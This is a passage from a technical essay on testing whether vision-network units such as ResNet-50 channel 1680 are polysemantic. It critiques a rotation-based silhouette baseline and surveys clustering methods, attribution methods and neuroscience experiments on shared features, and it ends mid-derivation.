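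### K-means always returns clusters

K-means splits any set of points into as many groups as the user requests. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and the user requests two clusters, K-means cuts the line in the middle. The point at 0.25 is then, on average, 0.125 away from the other points in its half and 0.5 away from those in the other half, so its silhouette coefficient is 0.75. Points beside the cut score about zero. The average coefficient over the whole line is 0.63, even though the line contains no clusters.

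Silhouettes tend to be much lower for CLIP codes, which have 512 coordinates, so 0.63 isn't a benchmark for channel 1680. But a positive score doesn't show that the patches form separate groups. Gupta and Kumar also kept the best score from four numbers of clusters, which raises the reported score a little more.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they sort brain cells by their responses. *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex* clusters 2,649 mouse neurons by how their activity changes during a listening task. It notes that when response properties vary continuously, cluster boundaries can be somewhat arbitrary and differ between algorithms.

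Channel 1680 is a better case than the evenly filled line because anyone can see that columns and foliage are different. The thousands of other channels are harder because nobody has inspected them, so we have to rely on the silhouette score instead of human judgment.

### Rotating the codes changes nothing

As mentioned earlier, Gupta and Kumar tried to get a baseline for the silhouette score by rotating a unit's codes at random and clustering them again. They measured distance as one minus the dot product of two codes. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix for any rotation $R$,

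$$(Rz_i)\cdot(Rz_j) = z_i^\top R^\top R\, z_j = z_i \cdot z_j$$

so every distance between patches stays the same. The silhouette depends only on those distances and on which patches share a cluster. K-means may settle on different clusters because it starts from random centres, but the rotation isn't responsible for that. Starting from the same patches, it makes the same assignments at every step. The procedure is like turning a map around to find out whether the towns on it are bunched together.

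The average rotated score $\mu_S$ therefore equals the real score $S$, and the standard deviation $\sigma_S$ is zero. That makes $z$ zero and the calibrated score $\hat S$ exactly 0.5 for every unit, whether or not its clusters are real. The AUROC (the probability that a random real unit outscores a random randomised one, counting ties as half) should also be 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

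Gupta and Kumar report an AUROC of 1.000 for this component in layer4 and 0.960 in layer3. They explain the 1.000 by saying that the rotations "destroy the geometric structure" that the silhouette measures, but elsewhere in the paper they say that rotations preserve distances. Rotations do preserve distances, and so leave that structure intact, which means something other than the test they describe must have produced the 1.000.

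The analysis may have given each patch its own rotation. That would scatter the 50 codes in random directions, with the cosine between any two usually within 0.1 of zero. Photographs have far more structure than random directions do, so 50 patches picked at random from Tiny-ImageNet would probably pass the test too. Or the analysis may have searched more thoroughly for a good clustering of the real patches than of the rotated ones. AUROC depends only on which score is higher, so even a tiny advantage would give 1.000 if every unit had it. In either case, the 1.000 would not be evidence that the units' patches form clusters.

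If $\hat S$ is always 0.5, no unit can have a Polysemanticity Index above 0.5, so a single higher value would show that the code does not match the description.

### Baselines that would work

A useful baseline is data that has no clusters but otherwise matches the real data. SigClust, a statistical test designed for small samples with many measurements, such as fifty patches with 512 coordinates each, builds this baseline by assuming that the points come from a single Gaussian cloud. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes how to fit a Gaussian to the data, simulate new datasets from it, split each of them in two with K-means, and check whether the real data split more cleanly than the simulated ones. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), which extends the idea to trees of clusters, puts the number of simulated datasets in the hundreds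 or thousands.

SigClust measures how clean a split is with the cluster index, the squared distances of the points from their own cluster's centre divided by their squared distances from the overall centre. Lower is cleaner. If one cuts a Gaussian cloud in half across its longest axis, the index is

$$CI = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along axis $j$ and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. When the longest axis holds 20 percent of the variance, the index is 0.87. When it holds nearly all of it, the index falls to 0.36, which would look like an excellent pair of clusters. The simulated cloud therefore has to be as stretched as the real one. (The formula assumes unlimited data. With 50 points, K-means finds cleaner splits by luck, which is a good reason to simulate.)

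*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) points out that rotation doesn't affect this index. This property ruins Gupta and Kumar's baseline, but it lets SigClust estimate only 512 variances instead of the 131,328 distinct entries of a full covariance matrix.

Passing the test would show only that the codes don't form a single Gaussian cloud, so a single curved or lopsided cloud could also pass. SigClust in its usual form can also miss a few outliers beside a large main group, but this matters little for channel 1680, whose clusters are almost equal in size.

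Even real clusters in CLIP's space may reveal little about the unit. Suppose channel 1680's patches come from five classes of building and five classes of plant. CLIP would separate almost any 50 patches from those ten classes into buildings and plants. A second baseline should use patches drawn from the same classes in the same proportions, regardless of how strongly they activate the unit. If channel 1680's patches separate no better than these, the clusters reflect the classes and do not show what about a courthouse or a hedge excites the unit.

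### The rankings change with the settings

Gupta and Kumar describe their rankings as robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but the correlations they report are low. The highest was the 0.42 mentioned earlier, between rankings based on 40 and 50 patches. With 30 patches the correlation was 0.41, and with 10 it was 0.21. The top 40 patches are all among the top 50, so even the 0.42 comes from rankings that share four fifths of their data. Squaring 0.42 gives about 0.18, so these rankings share only about 18 percent of their variance.

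The distinctness score $D$, which measures how clearly CLIP can name a unit's clusters, depends even more on the tools used to compute it. Gupta and Kumar recalculated $D$ for 200 units with a different CLIP text encoder, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the original ones.

Some of this instability may come from the calibration. The logistic function turns a $z$ of 5 into 0.993 and a $z$ of 8 into 0.9997, so units with quite different raw scores are almost tied, and small errors can reorder them. Twenty randomised samples also give only a rough estimate of each baseline. A unit can also move far in the ranking while its patches stay in the same clusters. A swap depends on cluster membership, which determines which donors are aligned, but Gupta and Kumar don't report how often patches change cluster.

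They acknowledge that distinctness is relative to CLIP and its vocabulary, and that K-means assumes convex clusters and may miss more complicated shapes. They also note that trivial differences such as lighting could produce a high silhouette score, and they recommend looking at the three component scores separately because a single index hides detail.

### Letting the data set the number of clusters

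DPMI, the later index from Gupta and Kumar (2026), infers the number of clusters with a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the data as a mix of Gaussian clusters. It can find a single cluster, so it doesn't have to split a unit that responds to only one kind of thing. The index combines the number of clusters with how distinct they are. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues also criticise methods that fix the number of clusters in advance, and set the number automatically for each neuron in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

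Gupta and Kumar tested DPMI in two settings where they had an independent measure of how polysemantic each neuron was. On an artificial benchmark, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true values and did better than seven alternatives. The correlation was only 0.255 on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, as on a clock face. Fourier analysis of such a network shows which frequencies each neuron responds to.

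The p-value for this weaker result is below $10^{-8}$, but a correlation of 0.255 needs only about 500 neurons to produce a p-value that small. The relationship is real but weak, accounting for about 6.5 percent of the variance in the ranks, compared with 57 percent on the artificial benchmark. The trained network seems the better guide to how DPMI would do on ResNet-50, though arithmetic is a very different task from classifying photographs. I wouldn't take a high score from either index as proof that a unit has two prototypes.

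DPMI could still improve the swap test by finding units that seem to have just one cluster. An experimenter could use K-means to split such a unit's patches in two anyway and run the usual swaps. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces and has subclusters for different poses, would be a good candidate. If donors from the same subcluster did better there too, by about as much as in the high-scoring units, explaining the published result wouldn't require a second prototype.

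### Differences that matter to CLIP and not to the unit

Choosing the right number of clusters doesn't help if the encoder puts the patches in the wrong space. CLIP learned from captions, which mostly name objects, but a vision unit may respond to something no caption would mention.

In *PURE*'s examples from ResNet-50, unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs in one cluster and the windmills in another. Unit 1032 seems to respond to lines that spread out from a point, and CLIP again groups the patches by the animal or object they show. Gupta and Kumar's method would count a windmill pasted over a dog's ear as a non-aligned donor, even though it might supply the same triangle.

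CLIP also encodes only the cropped patch, while the unit's activation depends on much of the surrounding photograph as well. Two columns with similar CLIP embeddings could therefore excite the unit for different reasons, one because of its shaft and the other because of the roofline above it.

One response is to keep the outside encoder but test its clusters on new inputs. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues did this for language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). For each neuron, they took 1,000 texts from the top one percent of activations, sorted them into five clusters with a sentence encoder, and had a language model describe each cluster. A language model then wrote ten new texts to fit each description. If the description was right, the new texts should have activated the neuron more strongly than 1,000 random texts did.

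For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the average AUROC was 0.65 over all five descriptions and 0.85 for each neuron's best one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.52 and 0.71. The best-of-five figures are inflated, because the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.61 by luck. The average for Llama is barely different from chance, so the descriptions of many clusters didn't predict the neuron's activation. The clusters themselves may have been wrong, or only their descriptions may have been. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that always using five clusters can't guarantee that the descriptions capture a neuron's most important concepts.

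The same check would be worth running on channel 1680 before any swap. If new photographs of foliage didn't excite the channel, foliage would be a poor candidate for a prototype, and it would be unsurprising that pasting foliage over a column lowers the activation. Whole photographs also avoid the seams that pasting creates.

### Sorting patches by what drove the unit

The alternative is to do without the outside encoder and cluster the patches by how the network itself arrived at each activation. Before the ReLU step, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the activations $h_i$ in the layer below:

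$$\tilde A = \sum_i w_i h_i + b$$

Each product $w_i h_i$ is one input's contribution. Suppose a unit has four inputs, and a column produces contributions of (4, 4, 0, 0) while a clump of foliage produces (0, 0, 4, 4). Both add up to 8, but from different inputs, so the cosine similarity between the two lists is zero. The either-or unit from the earlier toy examples might work this way. In the shared-feature unit, which responds to stripes, a column and foliage might both produce (8, 0, 0, 0), with a cosine similarity of one. Comparing contributions distinguishes these two units, which no number of swaps between columns and foliage could do.

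*PURE* applied this idea to ResNets in 2024. For each unit, it takes the 100 images with the highest activations and scores the units in the layer below on each image. A lower unit's score is its activation multiplied by the effect a small change in it would have on the unit under study. K-means then groups the images by these scores, and each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron. One ResNet-50 unit split into a virtual neuron for printed letters and another for orcas.

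The resulting groups were tighter and further apart in CLIP's space than groups based on the whole layer's activations. That is an odd measure for a method meant to improve on outside encoders. The method would score worse for keeping the windmills and dogs' ears together, even though the paper acknowledges that this would be the correct answer for unit 271. K-means also still has to split every unit. One unit had many top images from the class "lacewing", a kind of insect, and their scores were so similar that they dominated the clustering.

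Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, used the list of products $w_i h_i$ directly for neurons in the language model GPT-2 small, partly to reduce the risk of importing structure that isn't in the model's own computation. He merged similar examples step by step and stopped when the clusters were more than a set distance apart, so a neuron could have one cluster or six. To get more variety, he took the first 100 examples that reached at least 75 percent of the neuron's maximum, rather than the 100 strongest. In one neuron, examples of the common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a list of 50 top patches would contain about one example of the rare kind, if any.

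Multiplying the activations by the weights made the clusters more compact and farther apart. The typical distance within a cluster fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. More compact clusters aren't necessarily more accurate, but the weighting does remove information that has no effect on the neuron.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut a channel's input connections to separate its responses to different features. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and its inputs' average contributions for the two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47. They made two copies of the channel, then deleted the inputs that mattered mainly for cauliflowers from one and those that mattered mainly for clocks from the other. A third copy, with a weight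 of −1, corrects for the inputs that both copies kept, so the network's output doesn't change.

Hesse and colleagues did this for every channel in the layer whose two classes had a similarity below 0.5, then tested the copies on images they had not used to make the split. On images of the first class, the copy for that class produced 114 percent of the original activation and the other copy produced −9 percent. On images of the second class, the first copy produced −21 percent and the second 125 percent. This is good evidence that these channels are either-or units, because each class of image still activates the channel after the connections for the other class are removed. But they chose channels with dissimilar inputs, so we can't tell from this result how common such units are.

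*DUNE* (2026) does the same without class labels. It rescales each list of contributions to length one, so that only the mix of inputs counts. It then sorts the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without being told how many there are and leaves out ambiguous points. Finally, it divides the unit's weights among subunits that add up exactly to the original. In the vision transformer DINOv2, the images that most activated a subunit were more alike than those for the original units, scoring 65 against 36 on a scale of 0 to 100. The comparison uses the model's own representation instead of CLIP's. Three runs on the same data gave subunits that were 92 percent similar, but this isn't comparable with the 0.42 from Gupta and Kumar, who changed the data.

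All these methods use contributions from only the layer below, which limits what they can show. If columns and foliage already excite the same unit in that layer, their contributions will match even though the patches have nothing visible in common. Conversely, dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right may excite the neuron through separate inputs, though most people would still call them one feature. Different contributions show that patches excite the neuron by different routes, but not whether those routes carry different concepts.

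### Looking at the inputs during a swap

Contributions could improve the patch-swap test by providing a second way to decide which donors are aligned. The most informative donors are those on which the two methods disagree. For unit 271, with a dog's ear in the host, a windmill is non-aligned according to CLIP but may be aligned according to the unit's inputs. If windmills and ears with equal native activations do equally well in the swap, the boundary between CLIP's clusters is irrelevant to that unit.

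They can also show why the activation fell. Here are two invented accounts of what happens when foliage replaces a column on a courthouse:

| Contribution from | Column on courthouse | Foliage in park | Pasted foliage, weak input | Pasted foliage, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column inputs | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foliage inputs | 0 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Inputs with negative weights | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 |
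| Total | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The activation drops from 8 to 3 in both accounts, so recording only the total can't distinguish them. In the weak-input account, the foliage inputs respond less on a courthouse, perhaps because they respond fully only when the foliage is surrounded by a garden. In the suppressed account, they respond fully, but something else in the edited picture, such as the seam or the building, counteracts them. A third possibility is that the foliage inputs stay at zero, which would suggest that the pasted patch no longer contains whatever excited the unit in the park.

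ResNet-50 already computes all these numbers when it processes an edited photograph, so recording them requires no extra runs. But a channel at the end of layer4 also receives its own value from the previous block through a shortcut connection, and that value has to be traced back in the same way.

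## Could the clusters share one feature that people overlook?

Channel 1680 might respond to a single detail that occurs in both columns and foliage, such as thin vertical stripes, even though people see the two as unrelated and CLIP puts them in separate clusters. The shared-feature unit in the earlier toy examples works this way. Such a unit would seem polysemantic only because people sort its patches by the objects in them. *Zoom In* rejects this explanation for its best-known example, while one tradition in neuroscience takes it as a starting point.

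### Cat faces and car fronts

Unit 55 in mixed4e, a late layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues write that it responds to these separate things and "not some subtle shared feature". They cite only one kind of evidence for unit 55, a set of images optimised to excite it, but give seven kinds for the curve detectors, including a version of the circuit they rebuilt by setting the weights by hand.

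The images come from *Feature Visualization* (2017). The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. A single run usually ends at one kind of image, so the article optimises several images together and rewards differences between them. To compare two images, it first computes a Gram matrix for each,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y)$$

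where $A_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, so the matrix describes an image's textures but not where they are. The method then penalises the cosine similarity between the images' matrices. For unit 55 it produced cats, foxes and cars.

This is some evidence for separate features. If a shiny texture were enough to excite the unit, the optimisation would be unlikely to draw eyes and whiskers as well. But the penalty would also produce dissimilar images for a unit that needs one common feature, because the optimisation would keep that feature and vary everything else. *Feature Visualization* also warns that the pressure for variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

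The same article describes a unit whose first optimised image was misleading. Unit 143 in the layer mixed4a seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, since the image showed eyes and downward curves. When the method produced several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had a furry texture. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Someone who sorted those photographs by object would put the spoon and the dogs in different clusters, and might conclude that the unit was polysemantic.

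Olah and colleagues have better evidence for the units that combine dogs with cars. Those units take input from a car detector in layer mixed4c, whose weights favour car windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. A dog is unlikely to match that arrangement, so the later units seem to receive information about cars and dogs separately. This evidence doesn't cover unit 55, but a similar trace would show whether cat faces and car fronts also reach it through separate inputs.

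### Reducing a pear to its outline

The neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka and his coworkers assumed that a cell might respond to an object because of some simpler feature, and tried to isolate that feature by removing everything else. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) describes the procedure, which they used in anaesthetised monkeys on cells in area TE, the front part of the inferotemporal cortex.

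The researchers first showed the monkey many model animals and plants to find the objects that excited a cell most. They filmed these objects and used a computer to find the most effective image. Then they simplified that image step by step while recording the cell. The simplest combination of features that still produced the maximum response was the cell's "critical feature". For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with something projecting downwards from it.

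Another cell responded most to a model pear. Its critical feature was a rounded body with a rounded head pointing towards ten o'clock, joined by a smooth, concave neck. Tanaka and his coworkers then altered the shape to find out which parts mattered:

| Change to the shape | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Body alone or head alone | No response |
| Square head | No response |
| Body cut in half | Fell by 51% |
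| Sharp corners at the neck | Fell by 78% |
| Straight neck | Fell by 85% |
| Different width or length of projection | Little change |

So the cell required more than a curve but less than a whole pear. After studying hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most cells in this part of TE require features of intermediate complexity, more complex than an orientation, a colour or a simple texture but simpler than most whole objects. Objects that people wouldn't group together could easily share such a feature.

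The method doesn't show that a cell has only one critical feature, because it starts from the most effective object. If the pear cell had also responded to something unrelated, simplifying the pear would not have revealed it. To look for a shared feature in channel 1680, an experimenter would have to simplify a column and a clump of foliage separately and see whether both reduced to the same pattern. The answer could still depend on which simplifications the experimenter tried.

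Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*, replaced this judgment with an automatic search. They compared 560,000 fragments of natural photographs with the pictures they had shown to monkeys, and looked for the fragment whose resemblance to each picture best predicted the response. At face-selective sites, the best fragment's resemblance scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the responses to 104 pictures, but choosing the best of so many candidates inflates that figure. When they chose fragments using 500 pictures and tested them on 500 others, the correlation was 0.53. One fragment therefore accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in responses to new pictures, which is impressive for such a simple description but leaves plenty of room for a second feature.

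### Two image generators at one recording site

If a cell has one critical feature, it should favour images containing that feature, whatever else they show. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this idea with two image generators. DeePSim tends to produce patches of texture without coherent objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects. Wang and Ponce recorded from three visual areas in two macaques: V1, the intermediate area V4, and the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

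In each session they picked one recording site and ran a separate search with each generator. Both searches worked like the prototype searches by Rose and colleagues, guided by the site's average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each image appeared.

The images usually looked different overall but sometimes shared a recognisable part. At one inferotemporal site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red area in the same place. At another site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curved edge along its neck. Both sets of images excited this second site about equally.

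To check that such resemblances weren't just subjective impressions, Wang and Ponce ran the images through AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. At each of 169 positions in its last convolutional layer, they fitted a linear model that predicted the site's firing rate from the network's activations. The positions with the best predictions formed an "attribution mask", which marked the part of the picture most closely associated with the response. They averaged the model's weights over the largest well-predicted region and correlated these averages between the two searches, which compares the features that predicted the response regardless of where they were in the picture.

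The median correlation was 0.13 for two searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000006), but 0.13 is a low correlation. Individual values ranged from −0.18 to 0.60 at the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 at different sites, so many same-site pairs were no more alike than pairs from different sites. Noise in the recordings would lower the correlation even if both searches had found the same feature. Repeating a search with the same generator at the same site would show how high the correlation can get with this noise.

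The other main comparison used whole images. Wang and Ponce measured the similarity between each generator's most exciting images in the last stage of a ResNet-50 that had been trained to resist small, deliberate distortions. Similarity averaged 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites, with standard deviations of about 0.08. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a random same-site pair would be more similar than a random mismatched pair about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

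Even this small difference may not all be due to the sites. The 23,562 mismatched pairs are all the possible pairings between 154 sessions (154 × 153), and 46 percent of them compare different visual areas. The optimised images may differ between areas, so a fairer baseline would use only mismatched pairs from the same area. On the other hand, 69 of the 154 object searches didn't clearly raise the firing rate. The site had little influence on the images from those searches, which would make the real difference look smaller. A local resemblance could also have little effect on a score for the whole image.

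Wang and Ponce conclude that their results favour shared local features over superposition. The results suggest that many sites respond to some of the same features in very different pictures, but they are much weaker evidence against a site also responding to a second, unrelated feature. If channel 1680 responded separately to columns and to foliage, both searches might end at columns, which would leave its response to foliage undetected.

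Most of the recordings also combined the activity of several cells. Tanaka found that neighbouring cells in TE respond to similar but not identical features. Combining neighbours should therefore emphasise what they have in common and could hide a preference that only one of them has. It could also make two selective cells look like one polysemantic cell.

In the inferotemporal cortex, responses were stronger to texture images from about 50 to 90 milliseconds and to object images from about 110 milliseconds. Sites where the time courses for the two generators differed more also tended to have less similar images from the two (a correlation of −0.29). Wang and Ponce accept that superposition may still occur at particular moments. A cell could respond to one feature early and another late, and the average firing rate would combine the two. ResNet-50 computes a single activation for each position,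 so this mixing over time can't happen in channel 1680.

They also ran paired searches on units in artificial networks, and again found that images for the same unit were more alike than images for different units. Running the two searches on channel 1680 would be straightforward, and starting each from both a column and foliage would reduce the risk of finding only one of the channel's features.

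### Predicting responses to objects from responses to bodies

Some cells in the inferotemporal cortex respond mainly to bodies but also to a few objects. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same features explain both responses. They recorded from body-selective regions in macaques and fitted a model to the cells' responses to pictures of a computer-generated monkey. The model was a weighted sum of features from a version of ResNet-50. They then used it to predict responses to pictures of objects, which were not used in the fitting.

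The predictions correlated significantly and positively with the recorded responses in 93.7 percent of channels in the posterior region and 95.3 percent in the anterior one. If bodies and objects had excited these cells through entirely different features, a model fitted only to bodies should have failed on objects. But a significant correlation can still be weak, and the test included the objects with the highest and lowest predicted responses, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

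The next step was to find the shared feature. For an object that strongly excited a recording site, Lappe and colleagues looked for the most similar body image, counting only features that mattered to that site. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two images' lists of feature activations and $w$ is the site's list of weights, the similarity is

$$s = \frac{(a_1 \odot w)\cdot(a_2 \odot w)}{\lVert a_1 \odot w\rVert\,\lVert a_2 \odot w\rVert}$$

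where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Suppose the features are stripes, stone and leaves, with activations of (4, 3, 0) for a column and (4, 0, 3) for some foliage. Without weights, the similarity is 16/25, or 0.64. For a neuron that uses only stripes, with weights (1, 0, 0), it is 1. For a neuron that uses stone and leaves, with weights (0, 1, 1), it is zero. This is the same calculation as comparing a unit's input contributions, except that the weights come from a fitted model because nobody can read them from a monkey's brain.

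Finally, they traced each feature back to the pixels that affected it and combined the maps, giving most weight to features that were active in both images and important to the site. The highlighted parts of objects often resembled parts of a monkey's body. For example, long protruding parts matched arms and shoulders, and others matched tails, heads or torsos. Sometimes different parts of the same object were highlighted for different sites.

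These pictures are suggestive, but Lappe and colleagues chose them from sites where the model predicted object responses well, and picked the most similar pairs from among each site's top objects and bodies. They propose showing the monkeys only the highlighted fragments, which would be a better test. Some objects that strongly excited a site shared no visible feature with any of its top body images. Either the model missed a shared feature, or the site responded to something absent from the body images, in which case it may be polysemantic after all.

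Someone could apply the same test to channel 1680 by fitting a model to its responses to columns and using it to predict its responses to foliage. The model should transfer well if the channel is the shared-feature unit, because it would learn that stripes matter, and fail if the channel is the either-or unit, which responds to a column or to foliage. The columns would have to vary in how stripy they are, though, or the model couldn't learn that stripes matter.

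### Same word or same meaning?

This problem also arises in language models, where the word itself is an obvious candidate for the shared feature. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may combine two unrelated concepts, or it may simply respond to the word. To separate these possibilities, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a two-by-two design that compared pairs of sentences with the same or different target words and the same or different meanings.

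| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) twice | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and an unrelated word |

They tested nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, on 407 nouns and verbs that each have at least two distinct meanings. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the target word. They measured the overlap between two sentences mainly as the cosine similarity of their activations. In all nine models, sentences that shared only a word overlapped more on average than sentences that shared only a meaning.

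Their summary measure is the lexical contribution ratio,

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

where $M$ is the average overlap. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the overlap was 0.117 for pairs with only the word in common and 0.076 for pairs with only the meaning in common, and the ratio was 0.45. The difference of 0.041 is therefore 45 percent of the gap between sharing both and sharing neither, which must be about 0.09.

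This doesn't mean that the word accounts for 45 percent of the overlap. Suppose sharing a word adds $F$ to the overlap, sharing a meaning adds $G$, and sharing both adds $F+G$. Then

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{F-G}{F+G}, \qquad \frac{F}{F+G} = \frac{1+R_{\text{lex}}}{2}$$

so a ratio of 0.45 means that the word accounts for about 72 percent of the gap and the meaning for 28 percent. In GPT-2, a much smaller model, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which corresponds to a fall in the word's share from 87 to about 65 percent. That makes sense, since later layers have had more chance to work out which meaning fits the sentence.

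The calculation assumes that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found an interaction between them of less than 0.04 in every model, which they considered small. But if they measured it on the same scale as the overlap, an interaction close to 0.04 would be large for LLaMA-2-70B, where the whole gap is only about 0.09. Suitable synonyms were also available for only 251 of the 407 words, but the remaining words showed no significant difference in how much a change of meaning reduced the overlap.

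Overlap across a whole layer doesn't reveal what any particular neuron responds to, so they also looked at individual units. A sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a model's activations into simpler features) found one feature in GPT-2 that responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Ait Hou and Hwa take this to mean that the feature encodes word form. But it is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, and those words have no obvious form in common, so it may respond to something much more general. Equal responses to two meanings of a word don't show that a unit responds to the word, just as equal responses to columns and foliage don't show that channel 1680 responds to stripes.

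### Crossing objects with stripes

The same design would work for images if the experimenter varied the object and the suspected shared feature separately. The table shows how two of the earlier toy units would respond to photographs with and without thin vertical stripes.

| Photograph | Stripes? | Either-or unit | Shared-feature unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluted column | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Smooth column | No | 8 | 0 |
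| Reeds | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Broad leaves | No | 8 | 0 |
| Striped shirt | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| Plain shirt | No | 0 | 0 |

The shirts are included to detect units like the GPT-2 feature. A unit that responded to almost anything would also score 8 on the plain shirt.

With $A$ for the unit's activation, the ratio becomes

$$R_{\text{stripes}} = \frac{A_{\text{striped shirt}} - A_{\text{smooth column}}}{A_{\text{fluted column}} - A_{\text{plain shirt}}}$$

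and one can calculate it again with broad leaves and reeds in place of the two columns. It is 1 for the shared-feature unit and −1 for the either-or unit. A real unit might well fall in between. If it gave 8 to the fluted column, 5 to the smooth one, 3 to the striped shirt and nothing to the plain one, the ratio would be (3 − 5)/8, or −0.25. Stripes would matter to this unit, but the rest of the column would matter more.

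Images are harder to test than words for two reasons. Ait Hou and Hwa could read the shared feature directly from the text, but someone studying channel 1680 has to guess it first. Stripes could be the wrong guess, and a ratio of −1 would then rule out stripes but not some other shared feature. Simplifying images, running paired searches or tracing shared features back to pixels could suggest better candidates. Removing a visual feature without changing anything else is also difficult. Even a smooth column has two upright edges, so the experimenter would have to decide how close together lines must be to count as stripes.

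### Why swapping columns for foliage can't settle it

Swaps between columns and foliage can't separate the two explanations if every patch in both clusters has stripes. In the earlier table of toy units, such swaps use only the fluted columns and the reeds, and both units respond to each with 8.

The fall in activation that Gupta and Kumar measured with non-aligned donors doesn't show whether the clusters share a feature either. If the unit detects stripes found in both the column and the foliage, its activation could fall because the foliage's stripes are fainter, or because the pasted patch interrupts stripes that continued into the rest of the photograph. If the unit responds to either columns or foliage, weaker donors or seams could produce the same fall. Both explanations also predict a fall in the random condition, because a dog's face from an unrelated unit has no stripes, columns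 or leaves.

Selecting only the top 50 patches makes this problem hard to avoid. If channel 1680 activates strongly only when stripes are present, every patch in the top 50 will have stripes, and no swap between the clusters can remove them. If the channel is an either-or unit, the top 50 could well include some smooth columns or broad leaves. Finding one with no stripes anywhere else in the receptive field would count against the stripe explanation, even without a swap.

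## Is the response a peak around the prototype or a slope that runs through it?

Channel 1680's activation might peak at some ideal column, or it might keep rising as the columns become more extreme. If it keeps rising, the columns in its top 50 are only the most extreme ones in Tiny-ImageNet.

### Two shapes

Suppose a list of numbers, $x$, describes each image. A peaked unit's response depends on the distance from a preferred point $p$:

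$$r(x) = A\,e^{-\lVert x-p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $A$ is the height of the peak and $\sigma$ its width. A sloping unit's response depends on how far the image lies along a direction $c$:

$$r(x) = \max(0,\; c\cdot x + c_0)$$

where $c_0$ is a constant. Changes at right angles to $c$ make no difference.

In this example, the first coordinate measures how tall and stark the main shape is, and the second measures how leafy it is. The prototype is a stark, leafless column at (3, 0). The peaked unit has a height of 8 and a width of 2, and the sloping unit has $c = (2, 0)$ and $c_0 = 2$.

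| Image | Position | Peaked unit | Sloping unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less stark than the prototype | (1, 0) | 4.9 | 4 |
| Prototype | (3, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| Starker than the prototype | (5, 0) | 4.9 | 12 |
| Slightly leafy | (3, 2) | 4.9 | 8 |
| Leafier | (3, 4) | 1.1 | 8 |

If the dataset contains only leafless columns no starker than 3, both units respond most to the same photograph, but for the sloping unit that "prototype" is just the starkest one in the dataset.

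A slope can also produce clusters. Suppose the dataset has stark columns at (3, 0) and equally stark foliage at (3, 8), with almost nothing in between. The sloping unit responds to both with 8, so its top patches fall into two groups. The gap between the groups comes from the dataset, since the unit has a single preferred direction.

### What a single layer allows

A unit can't have a peak in the space of its own inputs. Before the ReLU step, its value is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the activations $h$ in the layer below:

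$$\tilde A(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

Let $h_1$ be the inputs produced by a column and $h_2$ those produced by foliage. Mixing them in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$ gives

$$\tilde A\big((1-t)h_1 + t h_2\big) = (1-t)\tilde A(h_1) + t\tilde A(h_2) \;\geq\; \min\big(\tilde A(h_1), \tilde A(h_2)\big)$$

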